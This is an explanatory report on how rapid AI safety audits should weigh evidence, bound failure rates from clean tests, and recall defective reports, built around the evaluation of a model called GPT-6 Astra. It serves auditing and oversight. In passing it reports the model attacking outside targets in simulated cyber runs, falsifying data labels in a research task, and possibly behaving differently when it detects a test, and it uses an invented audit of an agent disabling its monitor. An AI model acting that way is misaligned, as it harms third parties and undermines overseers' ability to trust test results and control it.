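# Evidence standards and recall procedures for rapid AI safety audits and evaluations

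## What a rapid AI safety audit is and who relies on it

A rapid AI safety audit is an outside check of an AI system, or of the company that built it, that must be finished in days or weeks. Companies use these audits to decide whether to release a model. Governments, customers and insurers use the reports to decide how far to trust it. The practice is young, and its practitioners have borrowed much of their vocabulary from accounting but have not yet taken on all the duties that accountants attach to those terms. The largest gap is in the duties that apply when a report turns out to be wrong.

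On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had ever deployed broadly. OpenAI had to judge, among other dangers, whether Astra might help someone make a biological weapon. One of the outside organisations that tested for this was SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what AI models know about biology and what they can do with that knowledge. The two had agreed on five business days for the assessment, but SecureBio got four, spread over six calendar days, and reduced the scope, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, which draws on SecureBio's own disclosure. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio helped write that standard, so it almost certainly knew about the gap.

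OpenAI included SecureBio's results in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks at launch. Astra had the highest score SecureBio had seen on its virology test. It also produced the first answer to earn full marks on a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, though SecureBio's experts had doubts about the answer's efficiency and reliability and were unsure whether it was feasible in practice. OpenAI rated Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk, one step below its top rating of "Critical", based on the findings in the card, most of which came from OpenAI's own tests. The card gives SecureBio's scores but not the number of days the testing took, so someone who read only the card could not have known how short the test was. None of this shows that the rating was wrong.

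### Four kinds of work that look alike

An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what an AI system can do or tends to do. It produces results such as "The model scored 57.8% on a virology test." An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, and it ends in a reported conclusion, such as "The company's safeguards meet the standard it published." Someone must set that standard beforehand and then take responsibility for saying whether the company met it. Here, "rapid audit" means either kind of work when a short deadline mainly determines its scope.

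*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses slightly different terms. It uses "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it. That is wider than the meaning of "evaluation" used here, which covers only tests of AI systems. "Assessment" covers both verification and evaluation. The paper defines an audit as a systematic assessment by a qualified party that gives assurance to others, and it proposes four AI Assurance Levels because assurance comes in degrees.

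Certification goes further than an audit. A certifier declares that a product or organisation meets a published standard, usually for a fixed term, and can withdraw the certificate. SecureBio issued scores and expert judgments on Astra, which are not a certificate.

Developers carry out internal reviews themselves, so these reviews are not independent, but they can be very quick because staff already have the model and need no contract to test it. In one case, a fast internal review led to more caution. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that evaluations "over the past few days", together with expert assessments, had led the company to conclude the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By the time of release, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, based on what it described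 as a mix of automated benchmarks and expert-driven assessments.

Internal reviews and outside evaluations are easy to confuse, as the Astra card shows. In an internal review, OpenAI ran 322 virology questions from SecureBio and reported a score of 55.78%. The card also includes an outside evaluation, in which SecureBio ran its own Virology Capabilities Test, which also has 322 questions, and reported 57.8%. OpenAI gives an adjusted score of 63.11% that counts refused questions as successes, whereas SecureBio leaves refused questions out. Someone who skims the card and sees SecureBio's name beside 63.11% could easily mistake that figure for SecureBio's own result.

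The label "third-party" also covers different kinds of work. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sorts outside work by purpose. Outsiders may confirm the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing their design, test the same safety claims with their own methods, or lend the developer expertise and extra labor during a busy period. The Forum describes this last kind of work as less about evaluating safety claims. All of it can be announced as third-party assessment, even though an outsider who only lent labor may not have checked any claims. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) reserves "third-party" for people outside any contract with the developer and calls contracted testers "second-party". By that definition, much of what the industry calls third-party testing is second-party.

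### The life of a report

A report begins with a claim, normally the developer's. In the Astra case, the claim was that the model needed the safeguards for High biological risk but not those for Critical.

The developer currently usually writes the criteria too. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats, and the company translates this into numerical cutoffs. For the virology questions, it set the cutoff at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. It had less evidence for some of the newer tests of Critical capability, so it based its preliminary cutoffs on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define metrics and criteria themselves, because an auditor who can only apply the company's criteria cannot find that those criteria are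 inadequate.

The evaluator gathers the evidence but depends on the developer for access to the model. SecureBio asks for versions as close as possible to the public release, and also for versions without safety filters or safety training, which show what the model could do if someone got around its safeguards. SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions, which can be tentative. After testing GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, it said it was uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user, because it had not systematically tested resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its restrictions).

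A named person then signs off on the report, which means taking responsibility for its release. The developer usually sees the text before publication. Under SecureBio's rules, a developer may point out confidential business information for redaction but may not remove unfavourable findings. The findings often appear both in a summary in the developer's system card and in the evaluator's own report. SecureBio issues its own report so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

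A relying party is anyone who makes a decision based on a report, and the developer is generally the first. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department, ISED, names policymakers, regulators, companies and individual consumers as expected users of evaluation reports, both to compare systems and to make decisions about deployment and oversight. In August 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, invited comments from users of AI evaluation reports and gave business decision-makers and procurement specialists as examples. Brundage and colleagues add investors and insurers, who need some measure of the risk before they can price it. These users differ widely in how much they know about the test. The developer's safety team knows what the evaluator left out, but a purchasing officer may know only that "independent experts" looked at the model.

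The last stage is recall, which means finding that a report is defective, warning the people who use it, and correcting, replacing or withdrawing it. The issuer is the obvious party to act, though the developer, a rival evaluator or a stranger may be the one who finds the defect. SecureBio commits to publishing errata if it finds errors or changes its opinion. Reaching readers is harder than publishing a correction, because an evaluator that posts a report on the web has no list of the people who relied on it, let alone of those who relied on a summary in someone else's document.

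### Why there is so little time

The developer sets the release date, and outside evaluators have to work in the time before it. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that they often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks the notice is short because the companies have all the bargaining power. If an evaluator insists on 20 days, the developer may release the model without its evaluation. Brundage and colleagues describe the contracts as custom and mostly invisible to the public, and say they give developers substantial influence over timing, scope and publication.

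Exact audit lengths are hard to find. Besides the four business days for Astra, one well-documented case is GPT-5.5, which SecureBio could use from 2 to 9 April 2026, eight calendar days counting both ends. SecureBio ran its benchmarks, and three of its scientists spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. The OpenAI card does not include the number of days for the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that also tested Astra. According to the card, limited testing time reduced the depth of the institute's analysis, and the institute could not complete its tests of whether Astra's actions as an autonomous agent could be monitored.

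The model may also change while the evaluator works. Developers save successive versions, known as checkpoints, and an evaluator may receive several. SecureBio had two for GPT-5.5 and ran its question-and-answer benchmarks on the later one. It also had several for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that came between GPT-5.5 and Astra. A footnote in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* explains that the results are for one "stated to be the representative launch candidate", so the report relies on what SecureBio was told about which version would launch. With each new checkpoint, the evaluator must also choose between repeating finished work and publishing results for a version the developer has already replaced.

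Auditors also lose time to limits on access. The GPT-5.5 checkpoints SecureBio tested still had their trained refusals, and they declined so many steps of one protein-design evaluation that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining answers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio also had a "railfree" version without learned refusals, so it could take its testing further.

Incidents also create deadlines, because when AI agents do damage, customers and officials want to know within weeks whether the fault is still there. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and evaluation, found soon afterwards that Astra might be Critical in cyber capability, and released it in early September. Outsiders had less than two months to influence what OpenAI did.

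Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimated for NPR that only a few dozen outside organisations worldwide do this work. People with the right skills are scarce, and they have often worked for the developers or alongside them, so independence is scarce too. Demand will grow because six large AI companies promised at the White House in September 2026 to work with outside auditors or evaluators. If the number of competent evaluators does not grow as well, each may have less time per model.

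### Too late or too early

The central difficulty with rapid audits is finishing in time to inform a decision while gathering enough evidence to support it. SecureBio has faced both problems. Its four days of work on Astra ended in time for the launch but were a fifth of the length that AEF-1 describes as often necessary. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations on 26 June 2026. The model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, whereas the best performers refuse more than 90%. This finding came too late for the limited release, but it could still inform later decisions about wider access.

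More time is the obvious remedy, and Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and say how extensive they must be. His case is strong where the alternative is four days. But models can change while a longer test is under way. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes "staggering changes to model performance" over the three months it took to finish and write up that evaluation. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it may mislead in some respects within days or weeks. At some point between four days and three months, further testing therefore adds less than is lost as the results go out of date, and nobody has shown where that point is. It presumably differs from one claim to the next. A slow audit can work for a company's governance practices, which change slowly, but not for the refusal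 rate of a model that its developer updates every month.

### Recalling a report and recalling a model

Recalling a model means taking the system out of use, while recalling a report means telling people to stop relying on all or part of a document. Either can happen without the other. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The model stayed on the market, and a week later OpenAI added an appendix to the model's card about a new product that runs on Astra. Conversely, if a developer withdraws a model because an audit found a serious flaw, the audit report should stand.

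Withdrawing a report should not be confused with withdrawing the model it covers. The withdrawal of a favourable report removes one reason for thinking a model safe, but it does not show that the model is dangerous. An evaluator who believes that it will cause a shutdown has a motive to keep quiet about an error. Customers also cannot infer from a model's continued sale that the report behind it still holds. In August 2026 OpenAI issued a new release of GPT-5.6 Sol under the old name, so SecureBio's report on the earlier version may be correct and yet describe a system that the customer is no longer using. In that case the report has expired, and readers should be notified even though nobody made an error.

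Recalling a report also takes different practical steps from recalling a model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off in one place, but copies of a report sit in procurement files and board papers that its author has never seen. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and copy, so a warning about the report may be the only recall available.

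## What counts as enough evidence

Whether a report is defective usually depends on whether its evidence was good enough on the day the evaluator issued it. AI evaluators have few if any binding rules about this, but auditors have had them for decades, and three sets of those rules are relevant to AI.

American auditors of public companies follow *AS 1105*, a standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). US government auditors follow the Yellow Book of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), whose rules on evidence for performance audits appear in GAO's *Requirements*. According to GAO's *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), the latest edition mainly changed the rules on quality management and the guidance on financial audits, so the evidence rules appear to have carried over. That edition applies to performance audits beginning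 on or after 15 December 2025.

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the standard accountants use to check something other than past financial results, such as compliance with a law. It fits AI best because a developer's claim about its safeguards is not a financial statement. People who are not accountants may use it only if they follow ethics and quality-control rules at least as demanding as the accounting profession's. They may claim compliance only if they meet all the relevant requirements. The IAASB warns against saying that work was done "by reference to" the standard, since readers may take that to mean compliance.

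### Sufficient, relevant and reliable

Audit evidence is all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, including information that contradicts what the company says. A developer's silence can also count as evidence. For example, the IAASB treats a developer's refusal to sign a statement the auditor asked for as evidence.

All three bodies distinguish between sufficiency, which measures the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness, which measures its quality. None of them sets a fixed amount. An auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a wrong claim is higher, and less when the evidence is of higher quality. GAO says there should be enough to persuade a knowledgeable person that the findings are reasonable.

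Evidence is relevant if it bears on the claim being tested. According to the PCAOB, this depends on the design of the test, its timing and the level of detail. Design includes whether the auditor is looking for an overstatement or an understatement. A developer has a commercial reason to understate how dangerous its model is, so an auditor should use settings that bring out the model's full ability. GPT-5.5's refusals in SecureBio's protein-design test are relevant to a claim about safeguards, but they reveal little about how much biology the model knows. Timing matters because a test of April's checkpoint is weaker evidence about the model on sale in June. Detail matters because an average refusal rate across all subjects can hide a very low rate in one of them.

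Reliability is the degree to which an auditor can trust the evidence. The PCAOB and the IAASB judge it mostly by where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. GAO puts more weight on whether repeated measurement gives consistent results, and it separately requires validity, meaning that the evidence represents what it is said to represent. Validity matters in AI evaluation because a written virology test may produce nearly the same score every time and still be a poor guide to whether a novice could carry out the laboratory work. This report treats validity as part of relevance.

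### Why more of the same may not help

The PCAOB states that more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for poor quality, while the IAASB says only that it may not. The IAASB's wording is more accurate, because whether more evidence can compensate depends on what is wrong with the evidence.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 40% of the time, but a fault in the test harness (the software that gives the model its tasks and records what it does) cuts off half of the successful attempts before they finish. The harness therefore records a success rate of about 20%. With 100 runs, the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is 4 percentage points. With 10,000 runs it falls to 0.4 points, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. The recorded rate is still about 20%, so the extra runs make the evaluator more confident in a wrong number.

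More runs reduce random error, but they can't fix a broken harness, a test of the wrong skill or a sample that the developer picked. Those problems call for a different kind of evidence. The IAASB notes that auditors ordinarily gain more assurance from consistent evidence of different kinds or from different sources than from the same items considered individually. In the example above, someone who read 20 transcripts would probably have noticed that the attempts ended too early. An evaluator with one day left should usually spend part of it reading transcripts.

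### Ranking the evidence an AI auditor may hold

Auditors have rules of thumb for reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is generally better than evidence from inside the company, and what the auditor obtains directly is better than what comes second-hand. Original documents are better than copies. A company's own records are more reliable when it has effective controls over how staff create and change them. For AI, these rules suggest the following order, from the easiest evidence to check to the hardest:

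1. **The auditor's own runs and logs.** The auditor chose the prompts, saw the outputs and can repeat the test.
2. **Raw developer records**, such as complete transcripts, training logs and incident tickets. The auditor can score them again, but should first test whether they are accurate and complete, or test the developer's controls over them.
3. **Developer summaries**, such as system cards and tables of results. These contain the outcome but often leave out the choices that produced it.
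4. **Attestations**, or signed statements that something is true. The auditor cannot check the fact directly, but knows who vouched for it and when.
5. **Interviews.** Answers can be vague, and people may later remember them differently.

Live demonstrations rank somewhere near the raw records as evidence. An auditor who watches the developer's staff operate a safeguard sees it directly, but only at that moment, and the PCAOB cautions that people may perform a procedure differently when observed. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so the same caution applies even to tests the auditor runs.

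Reports by outside experts whom the developer has hired are harder to weigh. Under the PCAOB's detailed rules for what it calls a company's specialist, the auditor needs more persuasive evidence about the expert's work when the conclusion depends heavily on it, when the risk of error is high or when the company can influence the expert's judgment. The auditor needs less when the expert is more skilled. An excellent red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) may therefore deserve more trust than a mediocre one, even if the developer pays both. But the auditor should find out who chose the questions and who could change the report.

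Attestations rank above interviews mainly because someone has to sign them. Under ISAE 3000, auditors must ask the company for a written statement that it has given them all the relevant information it is aware of. They must also compare written statements on important matters with the other evidence, and consider whether the people who signed could be expected to know the facts. A chief executive's signature is weak evidence about which filter was running on a test server, so the engineer who configured the server would be a better signatory.

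Interviews are the weakest kind of evidence, and the PCAOB does not allow an auditor to conclude from interviews with company staff alone that a control works. But they can help the auditor find out which records to request. For example, an engineer may mention a failed test that is missing from the documents the developer handed over. According to GAO, people's accounts are more reliable when they can speak freely, so the auditor should note whether a manager was in the room.

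### Where the ranking fails

The ranking puts clean logs from the auditor's own runs at the top, but a faulty harness can also produce clean logs. If the harness never gave the model the search tool it needed, the transcripts will be complete and the failures consistent, but the result will be wrong. OpenAI's revision of Astra's HealthBench scores shows that misconfigured runs can get into a published document, even from a well-resourced company. Before relying on a run of failures, the evaluator runs a control test, either by giving the harness a task that the model can certainly do or by running another model with a known score. If the control test does not produce the expected success, the harness is at fault.

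Raw records can be genuine and still mislead if the developer chose which ones to share. Five hundred authentic transcripts out of 50,000 may be the 500 in which nothing went wrong. Auditors must therefore check company information for completeness as well as accuracy. The same problem arises when the auditor chooses what to examine. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor who picks out suspicious items cannot project the results to the whole population. If an evaluator tries 100 especially dangerous prompts and the model answers 30 of them, that is a serious finding, but it does not mean that the model answers 30% of all dangerous requests.

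A document can also prove less than it appears to. The Center for Audit Quality (2019) advises that checking whether someone signed off on a management review provides little or no evidence, by itself, that the review worked. For example, an AI developer might show an auditor a release form signed by its whole safety committee. The form is good evidence that the committee signed, but to learn whether the committee examined the risks, the auditor would need to see what information it had, which problems it raised and what was done about them.

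Outside evidence may lose its value if it arrives through the developer. Suppose the developer forwards an independent laboratory's results as a spreadsheet. Under a newer paragraph of AS 1105, the PCAOB's audit evidence standard, the auditor should find out where the file came from and how the company handled it. The auditor should also either test whether the company changed the file or test the controls over such changes. The paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to WICPA's *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025). An AI auditor can often simply ask the laboratory for the file instead.

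Finally, the ranking depends on the assumption that the developer wants to look safe. A developer's statement is stronger evidence than usual when it hurts the developer's own interests. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. This was a developer summary, the third kind of evidence on the list, but OpenAI had little to gain by exaggerating (though some people suspect AI companies of advertising their models' power in this way). Developers may also be better than outsiders at getting their models to perform at their best. If the developer's staff can get a model to complete a dangerous task and the auditor cannot, the auditor's failure should not outweigh the staff's success.

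The ranking indicates how well someone can check a piece of evidence. An auditor should first decide whether the evidence is relevant, because evidence that is easy to check is useless if it concerns the wrong question.

### A minimum evidence file

Under ISAE 3000, an auditor's records must allow an experienced practitioner with no previous connection to the job to understand what the auditor did, what the results were and which judgments mattered. This is a sensible target for a report on a rapid AI audit or evaluation too. Such a reader would need at least eight things.

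| Item | What the file should contain | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and safeguards | The version's identifier, the test dates, and which filters and trained refusals were active | Links the results to a particular product |
| Prompts and tools | Full instructions, available tools, and limits on time and text length | A model may fail only because it lacked a tool or ran out of time |
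| Number of runs | Runs planned and runs completed for each task | One success in 3 attempts means something different from one in 300, and a shortfall may mean the evaluator stopped early |
| Exclusions | Every refused, crashed or discarded run, with the reason | Leaving runs out can move a score in either direction |
| Scoring rules and error rate | The marking scheme, who or what applied it, and how often it erred on a hand-checked sample | Even a small scoring error can swamp a rare result |
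| Raw transcripts | Complete inputs, outputs and tool use | Others can score the runs again and look for faults |
| Access refused | What the evaluator asked for, and the developer's answer | Marks the questions that the evaluator could not examine |
| Facts taken on trust | Each fact, who stated it, and how that person would know | If a fact proves false, the evaluator can find every conclusion that depended on it |

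Exclusions deserve more attention than they usually get. They explain why OpenAI's adjusted virology score for Astra differs from SecureBio's, and both ways of treating refusals are defensible. Readers can convert one score into the other only if they know the number of refusals.

Scoring errors matter most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in 10% of runs, and an automatic scorer misses 10% of those answers and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The scorer will flag 13.5% of runs (9% correctly and 4.5% wrongly), so a third of its flags are wrong. A reader needs both error rates to calculate the true rate, which is the reported rate minus the false-flag rate, divided by one minus the sum of the two error rates. Here that gives (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 10%.

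Some transcripts are too dangerous to publish because they may contain instructions for making a weapon. The evaluator should keep these in the file and let qualified reviewers read them under supervision.

The last two items come from auditing practice. The IAASB distinguishes limits that the company imposes from those caused by the timing of the work or by accidents. An AI evaluator should do the same, because a refusal and a shortage of time have different implications for the developer's candour. A refusal does not limit the scope if the evaluator can get equally good evidence another way.

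For now, auditors have to take some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose a scheme in which auditors can rule out significant deception by the developer only at the highest assurance level, which nobody can yet achieve in practice. They also want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically if any of them fails. A list of trusted facts would supply many of those assumptions.

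Published guidance for AI evaluations already covers much of what an audit file should contain. The most specific is STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025 for reports on chemical and biological tests. STREAM asks developers to identify the model version they tested and how it relates to the one they launched. It also asks them to describe the safeguards, the methods used to draw out the model's abilities, the scoring, the number of runs, and how they checked any automatic scorer. In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance on how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests. Neither document is binding. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

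Most of this file should take little time to compile, even in a four-day test, because software can save the version, prompts, tools, runs and transcripts automatically. The evaluator can mostly build the lists of refusals and trusted facts by writing them down as they come up. Measuring the scorer's error rate takes much more time, since people with scarce expertise must mark a sample by hand. An evaluator who has no time for it can write "error rate unknown", but then should not draw conclusions from small differences in score.

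### Deadlines and the burden of proof

A deadline may narrow what an evaluator concludes, but it should not lower the evidence needed for a given conclusion. The argument for this has three premises:

1. The evidence that a conclusion needs depends on what the conclusion claims and how serious an error would be.
2. A shorter deadline changes neither of these.
3. An evaluator who lacks the evidence for one conclusion can state a weaker one, or decline to state any.

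For example, four days might be too short to support the claim "this model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon", but might be long enough to support "this checkpoint, with its refusals active, scored 57.8% on this virology test". The second claim is narrower, but the evidence for it can be as good as if the evaluator had spent a month.

Auditors already work this way. When evidence is weak, GAO suggests seeking corroboration, changing the scope so the audit doesn't need that evidence, or limiting the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who cannot get sufficient appropriate evidence must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or withdraw where the law permits. This applies even when the auditor has found no problems, because they may not have looked hard enough. If it is clear from the start that the client's restrictions will prevent any conclusion,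 the auditor should generally refuse the work as an assurance engagement.

One objection to the first premise comes from the standards themselves. The IAASB lets auditors weigh the cost of evidence against its usefulness, and time and cost may limit the procedures they use in limited assurance work, the weaker of the two standard levels. However, an auditor who does less work under limited assurance must also give a weaker conclusion and tell readers that the assurance is substantially lower. The work must still raise readers' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential. Auditors therefore have some discretion at the margin, but the IAASB doesn't let them give an ordinary, unqualified conclusion when circumstances have kept them from getting the evidence it requires.

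A more practical objection, and a correct one, is that urgent decisions cannot wait for good evidence. If a model may be helping criminals attack hospitals today, officials should not wait three months for a thorough audit before restricting it. Suppose a precaution imposes a burden C and would prevent a harm L that has probability p. The precaution is worth taking when p × L is greater than C. If the harm is a thousand times as large as the burden, a probability of just over one in a thousand is enough.

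But this is a reason to act on weak evidence, and it doesn't justify the evaluator in describing that evidence as strong. The official needs an honest estimate of p to make the calculation. OpenAI's decision about Astra in August 2026 followed this pattern, with the company treating the modest conclusion "We cannot rule it out" as sufficient grounds for tighter controls.

Urgency also justifies release less often than developers might like. When the question is whether to launch a model, thin evidence of safety leaves p high, so the same calculation favours waiting. A launch date is usually a commercial choice, not an emergency. But an official might reasonably release a model after two days of testing if, for example, defenders need it immediately to stop an ongoing attack. The evaluator's report should still state that the testing took two days and list what the evaluator left out.

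The second premise can also fail because urgent decisions are often the ones with the highest stakes. A shorter deadline may then come with greater risk, and the PCAOB's rules call for more evidence when risk is greater. For the most dangerous capabilities, an evaluator with a few days may be unable to offer any assurance of safety, but can still report what happened in testing. One verified transcript of a model completing a dangerous task is enough to show that it can do so, however short the test was. Far more evidence is needed to show that a model cannot complete the task, and how much more is partly a statistical question.

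The third premise is open to abuse, because an evaluator who finds something alarming could drop that part of the work and call the result a narrower scope. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may not agree to change the terms of an engagement without a reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. AI evaluators should adopt the same rule. They may leave out a test they never ran, provided they say so, but they should not omit one because of its result.

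Some readers may also assume that a model is safe because outsiders tested it, however narrow the outsiders' conclusions were. The argument about deadlines depends on readers noticing the limits, and anyone who saw only OpenAI's card for Astra could not have known how short SecureBio's test was. Careful wording in the evaluator's own report cannot fully solve this, since the developer writes the summary that most people read. ISAE 3000 helps a little, because a limited assurance report ordinarily describes the work in more detail than a reasonable assurance report does. Evaluators could also put the length of the test and the most important missing evidence in the same sentence as the result, where a developer would find them hardest to leave out.

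## What a short test proves when it finds nothing

A single transcript can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous, but a hundred transcripts without a failure show much less, because the failure may be rare or may appear only in situations the evaluator never set up. A test that finds nothing gives an upper bound on how often the failure is likely to happen under the test's conditions, and that bound is usually higher than readers expect.

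Failures also need careful interpretation. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment, where other AI models generated the responses from tools and the internet. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the challenge and attacked outside targets, for example by submitting malicious code to an open-source project. These runs show that Astra can behave this way in such a simulation, but Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be fake. AISI explains in OpenAI's card that the result is notably weaker evidence about real-world behavior if Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are simulated.

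Failure rates are even harder to generalize, as with any hand-picked sample. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, advises caution about the failure rates it reports from deliberate searches, partly because its scenarios often contain details tailored to the models it was testing. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if a model behaves differently in tests and in real use, a test can still support the claim that a failure happened under the tested conditions, but gives weaker support to claims about how common the failure is.

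### The bound from a clean test

Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of runs, and the runs are independent, so the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n runs are clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

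Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

In an invented audit, an evaluator runs a coding agent 300 times to see whether it will switch off the software that monitors it. The agent leaves the monitor alone every time. The full formula gives an upper bound of 0.99% on the shutoff rate, and the shortcut gives 1%.

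This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a test of this size would come out clean at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%. A rate of 1% is also not low for a widely used product, since it would allow 10,000 failures in a million uses. The evaluator would need about three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one in a million.

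Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and sabotage, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) of a simulated research task. At that rate, a test of 300 independent runs has a 60% chance of missing the falsification entirely. An evaluator would need about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Apollo had only three days with Astra, yet completed at least 30,000 runs of this task in two versions. A short test can therefore include many runs when they are automated. A deadline is more likely to limit how many different situations the evaluator can build and how much time is left to check whether they resemble real use.

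### Repeating the same scenarios

The bound is weaker if the evaluator in the invented audit wrote only 30 scenarios and ran each one 10 times. An agent that leaves the monitor alone in one run of a scenario will probably leave it alone in the next, so repeats add less information than new scenarios would. The higher the correlation between repeats, ρ, the less information they add. ρ is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if repeats always agree.

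Suppose m runs of one scenario each have variance v, and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their total is the sum of m terms of size v and m(m − 1) covariance terms of size ρv, which equals m × v × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]. If the runs were independent, it would be m × v. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is called the design effect, and dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size.

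With 10 repeats and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 300 runs are then worth about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from about 1.0% to about 5.3%. Other ways of spending the same 300 runs, with the same correlation, give very different bounds:

| Design | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 scenarios, once each | 1 | 300 | 1.0% |
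| 100 scenarios, 3 times each | 2 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 30 scenarios, 10 times each | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 10 scenarios, 30 times each | 15.5 | 19 | 14.3% |

These figures are approximate, because the design effect concerns variances and the bound concerns the chance of seeing no failures. If failure rates vary between scenarios according to a beta distribution, which is a common assumption, the bound for 30 scenarios is about 3.4%, compared with 9.5% if repeats always agree. An evaluator can't estimate the correlation between repeats from a clean test, because every result is the same. They have to estimate it from earlier tests in which some runs failed, or give the bound for several values.

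The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit in which the developers ran 16 scenarios 20 times each, for a total of 320 runs per model. If a model passed all 320, the simple formula would give a bound of 0.9%, but a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 9.4%. The developers also drop runs that never reached the point of decision, had a faulty setup or showed signs that the model recognised the test, so the actual sample is smaller still.

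An evaluator with a fixed number of runs should therefore usually prefer new scenarios to repeats. But good scenarios take experts time to write, and if an AI model rewords existing ones instead, the results may be almost as closely correlated as those from repeats. Even 300 different scenarios are not a random sample of real use, so the bound applies only to situations like those the evaluator thought of.

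### The chance of catching a real fault

Most relying parties want to know whether the model has a serious fault. They can't tell that directly from a bound on failures in testing, because they also need to know how likely the test was to catch such a fault.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models, or 5%, have a particular fault, and a test detects 60% of faulty models and never raises a false alarm. The test catches 30 faulty models and passes the other 970 models, 20 of which are faulty. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of a fault from 5% to about 2.1%. If the test detects only 20% of faulty models, it catches 10 and passes 990, of which 40 are faulty, so a clean result lowers the probability only to about 4.0%.

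In general, if π is the probability of a fault before the test and d is the detection rate, the probability after a clean result is:

π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)]

A clean result multiplies the odds of a fault by 1 − d, where d is the test's chance of detecting the fault if it exists. This multiplier is the most useful number for an evaluator to report, because people relying on the result may disagree about the starting probability. Someone who started at 50% would end at about 29% if d is 60%, and at about 44% if d is 20%.

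False alarms weaken clean results as well. If the test flags a proportion d of faulty models and wrongly flags a proportion f of sound ones, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is faulty by (1 − d)/(1 − f). When the test flags faulty and sound models equally often, this ratio equals one, and a clean result provides no evidence that the model is sound.

A second clean test lowers the odds of a fault further, but only if it misses different faults from the first. If two unrelated tests each have a 60% chance of detecting a fault and both find nothing, a 5% probability of a fault would fall to about 0.8%. Repeating the first test with the same scenarios might leave the probability close to the 2.1% it reached after the first run.

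Detection depends partly on the size of the test. If a fault appears in 1% of runs, 300 independent runs will catch it about 95% of the time, but an effective sample of 55 will catch it only about 42% of the time. If the fault never appears under test conditions, more runs won't detect it.

### Why short tests miss faults

One reason a short test can miss an ability is weak elicitation. Elicitation means drawing out what a model can do or tends to do, by giving it better prompts, better tools or extra training. An evaluator with four days may have time only for the obvious prompts, and may then wrongly conclude that the model lacks an ability those prompts failed to draw out.

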